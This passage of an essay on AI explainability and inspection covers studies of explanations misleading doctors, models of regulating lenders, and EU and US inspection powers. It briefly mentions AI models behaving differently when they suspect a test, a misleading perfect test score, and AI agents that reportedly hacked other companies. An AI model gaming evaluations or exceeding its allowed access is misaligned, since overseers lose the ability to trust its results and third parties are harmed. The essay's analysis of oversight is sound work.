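Explanations did help people notice wrong answers when they contained a visible contradiction. One answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. This benefit may shrink as AI models get better at writing consistent text.

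Sources can mislead doctors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians dermatology questions, first without help and then with an AI's answer and the passages it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

The harm occurred mostly when the citations looked convincing. When a physician had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, the physician deferred to the AI in 15 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 2 of 25 if none did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the convincing ones may have come with harder questions. But the result suggests that doctors mostly checked whether the source fitted the answer, which is easier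 than checking whether the answer was right.

Other experiments found small benefits or none. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI that gave no explanations and 82.7% with AI that explained itself in terms a dermatologist would use, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which AI raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Explanations added less than one percentage point, which could have been chance.

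Training doctors to be careful doesn't seem to be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those given sound advice.

Explanations are more useful to specialists who examine a whole system. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited the patient. It also describes models that appeared to recognise Covid-19 in chest X-rays but relied on details such as the letter "R" that marks the right side of the image. Unlike a doctor with five minutes for one patient, an inspector who finds such a pattern can test it on thousands of images and make the developer correct it.

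Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, go further and argue that explanations could do the people who receive them more harm than good. Judges who know they must write down their reasons may think more carefully, but software that produces an explanation after the decision doesn't improve the decision. It is, however, effective at making people accept the result. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues overlook the company's staff, who may design a system differently if they know they will have to explain it. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, note that US credit law has pushed the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax to develop models that can produce clearer reasons. A refused applicant can also use a stated reason to correct a mistake. But the experiments give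 little support to the idea that a hospital could do without inspectors because its AI provides explanations.

### Asking a lender the right question

A regulator could ban complex models or demand explanations of them. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, worked out which is better in an economic model of a regulator and a lender. The lender wants the most accurate credit score. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between ethnic groups, but can understand only a short summary of how a few facts affect the score on average. It has two options:

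1. Allow only simple models that it can read in full. The lender then does exactly what the regulator wants, but the score leaves out a lot of useful information.
2. Allow any model, but set limits on what the summary may show. The lender then decides everything that the summary doesn't cover.

The second option is better for the regulator if

D < M,

where D is the part of their disagreement that the summary fails to capture, and M is the amount by which the best simple model misses the regulator's ideal score. Both are averages of squared differences.

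Suppose the lender's score deducts 15 points more than the regulator would like from people with a short credit history, who are 20% of applicants, and the two otherwise agree. The best simple model misses the regulator's ideal score by 5 points on average, so M is about 25. If the summary covers credit history, the regulator can make the lender remove the 15-point difference, and D is 0. If the summary covers income instead, and income is unrelated to credit history, the regulator can only raise or lower everyone's score by the same amount, and D is 15² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 36. So the regulator should allow the complex model if the summary covers credit history, but ban it if the summary can cover only income.

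Income might well matter most to the score, and software that explains a model usually reports the most important facts first. Blattner and colleagues conclude that a regulator should ask about any point on which it disagrees with the lender, even if that point has little effect on the score.

They tested this on about 300,000 credit files with 518 facts about each borrower. Without regulation, the lender would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. A simple model reduced the gap by only 1 point and predicted defaults considerably worse. Limits based on a general summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and limits based on a targeted summary almost eliminated it, while the score still predicted defaults well.

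This is a serious challenge to Rudin's preference for readable models, since both the lender and the regulator did better with a complex one. But the result depends on the regulator receiving a truthful summary and knowing in advance where it disagrees with the lender. A regulator who asked targeted questions would have missed the asthma pattern in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model unless somebody already suspected it. The "simple model" in the credit test was also a formula with a few variables, and a better model that was still readable might have come closer to the complex one.

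### When full explanations drive companies out

Mohammadi and colleagues asked how much explanation companies should have to give their customers. In their model, two companies compete on price, quality and explanations. A customer's benefit from buying is

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d,

where q is the product's quality, θ is how much this customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the cost of an unsatisfying explanation. It depends on how much customers care about explanations (t), how badly the company's style of explanation suits this customer (d), and how much the company explains (ξ, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything).

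Full explanations can leave customers worse off, even though explanations in the model cost nothing and don't reduce accuracy. If both companies explain everything, customers no longer have a reason to prefer one company's explanations, and the two have to compete harder on price. For example, say each company serves 500 customers and has spent $10,000 on quality. With no explanations, each can charge $180 above the cost of serving a customer and make a profit of $80,000. With half explanations, each can charge $90 above that cost and make $35,000. With full explanations, competition forces each to charge no more than that cost, and each loses its $10,000. If companies foresee this, they leave the market, and customers get no product or explanation.

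The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that compulsory explanations, set at the right level, left society at least as well off as optional ones, and that the danger came from requiring too much. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers* that the researchers now recommend letting companies choose, partly because this may encourage them to offer better products.

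Their model also leaves out the main reasons for inspecting AI. Customers can see the quality of each product before they buy, so there are no hidden defects for an explanation to reveal. Everybody buys from one of the two companies, so nobody is harmed by the decisions of a system that somebody else bought. The model gives a good reason not to make an insurer explain every detail of its prices to customers who can compare them, but it is little help in deciding whether an inspector should examine a system that refuses loans.

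In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Walter Zhang of the Wharton School argues that companies with many rivals tend to use opaque models to offer customers better deals, while a monopolist can use the same models to charge each customer as much as possible. He adds that a simple rule can discriminate more than a complex model, so regulators shouldn't assume a rule is fair just because they can read it.

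### What inspectors of AI can examine

What an inspector can find depends on what the developer has to hand over.

| Access | What an inspector can find | What an inspector can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs: the inspector sends questions or cases and sees the answers | Error rates, gaps between groups, the effect of changing one fact such as a surname | Rare failures, and behaviour that changes when a model suspects a test |
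| Records: training data, test results, incident reports, instructions to staff | Poor results that the company didn't publish, and faults it already knew about | Anything that the company never noticed or wrote down |
| The model itself: its parameters and internal activity | Signs that a model recognises a test, and how it behaves when the inspector suppresses them | Reasons that current tools can't detect |

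The access inspectors need depends on what they are trying to find out. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cars by measuring their emissions on real roads. It took internal records to show how UnitedHealth's managers expected staff to use the company's predictions. Anthropic needed access to the model itself to discover that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test score was misleading. Blattner and colleagues recommend a targeted summary, which a regulator could calculate using only the model's scores on realistic applications.

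The European Union can now ask for all three. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists separate powers to request documents and to require a company to take corrective measures.

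Source code reveals less about a neural network than about Horizon or MCAS, because most of the network's behaviour depends on its parameters. A draft of the detailed rules listed parameters among the things the Commission could request, according to the law firm CMS. The final rules took effect on 10 August and also cover how the Commission chooses experts and protects confidential information, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains.

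The first test of these powers may come soon. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

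Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exclusion makes less sense for an AI agent that can reach other companies' computers during a test than for a camera, which can't hurt customers while still in the laboratory.

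The United States relies on a voluntary arrangement. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. It points out that the government used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Inspectors may have found and corrected serious problems, but a hospital choosing between two models can't learn anything from an inspection whose results are secret.

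Medical device reviewers work mostly from records. The FDA examines the maker's description of an AI device and the results of the maker's own tests, which don't always include tests on patients. To partly address the problem of software that keeps changing, the FDA lets a maker submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new review. In the EU, makers of most AI medical devices choose and pay a private organisation to certify the devices, which is the same weakness found in credit ratings and Gujarat's pollution audits.

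### The case against compulsory inspection

Inspection can cause deaths by delaying good products. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new medicines in the United States without keeping many useless ones off the market. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for a drug that kills people but rarely hears about patients who died waiting for one. But the FDA's caution also kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children elsewhere.

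Whether an inspection is worth the delay depends on how quickly people would discover a bad product without it. Suppose a good diagnostic system saves 100 lives a month, a bad one causes 50 deaths a month, and a six-month inspection can always tell them apart. If the system is good, 600 people die during the inspection whom it would have saved. If the system is bad and doctors would take three years to notice, the inspection prevents 1,800 deaths. It is therefore worth doing if the chance that the system is bad is above 25%. If doctors would notice in three months, the inspection prevents only 150 deaths, and the chance that the system is bad would have to be above 80%. Regulators could reasonably let products onto the market early when failures are obvious, as long as somebody monitors them. The argument for inspecting first is much stronger when failures are hard to see. Faster inspections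 also strengthen it. If the inspection took one month and doctors would need three years to notice a bad system, a 6% chance that the system is bad would be enough to justify inspecting it.

Inspection also favours large companies. A $1 million inspection costs $2 per user for a developer with 500,000 users and $200 per user for one with 5,000. An established company might welcome an expensive requirement that keeps new competitors out. A government could reduce this problem by charging developers in proportion to their sales and paying inspectors from a common fund, as in Gujarat. It could also inspect a widely used model once, so that small companies building products on it would have to test only what they added.

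Capture is harder to prevent. Sowell warned that officials may go easy on an industry that could later employ them, and most of the people best able to inspect advanced AI models work for the companies that build them. A government that can't match the companies' salaries may delegate inspection to the developers, as the FAA did with Boeing. An official certificate can then be worse than none, because buyers who trust it stop looking for problems themselves. Financial regulators encouraged reliance on credit ratings by writing them into their rules, so many institutions had to use the ratings whether or not they believed them.

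Opponents of compulsory inspection can point out that *Consumer Reports* and UL both began without a government order. Private testers can examine a chatbot without one too, since anybody can buy a subscription, ask it a thousand questions and publish the results. But a bank's lending system is not sold to the public, so outsiders can test it only if the bank agrees or the law requires the bank to let them.
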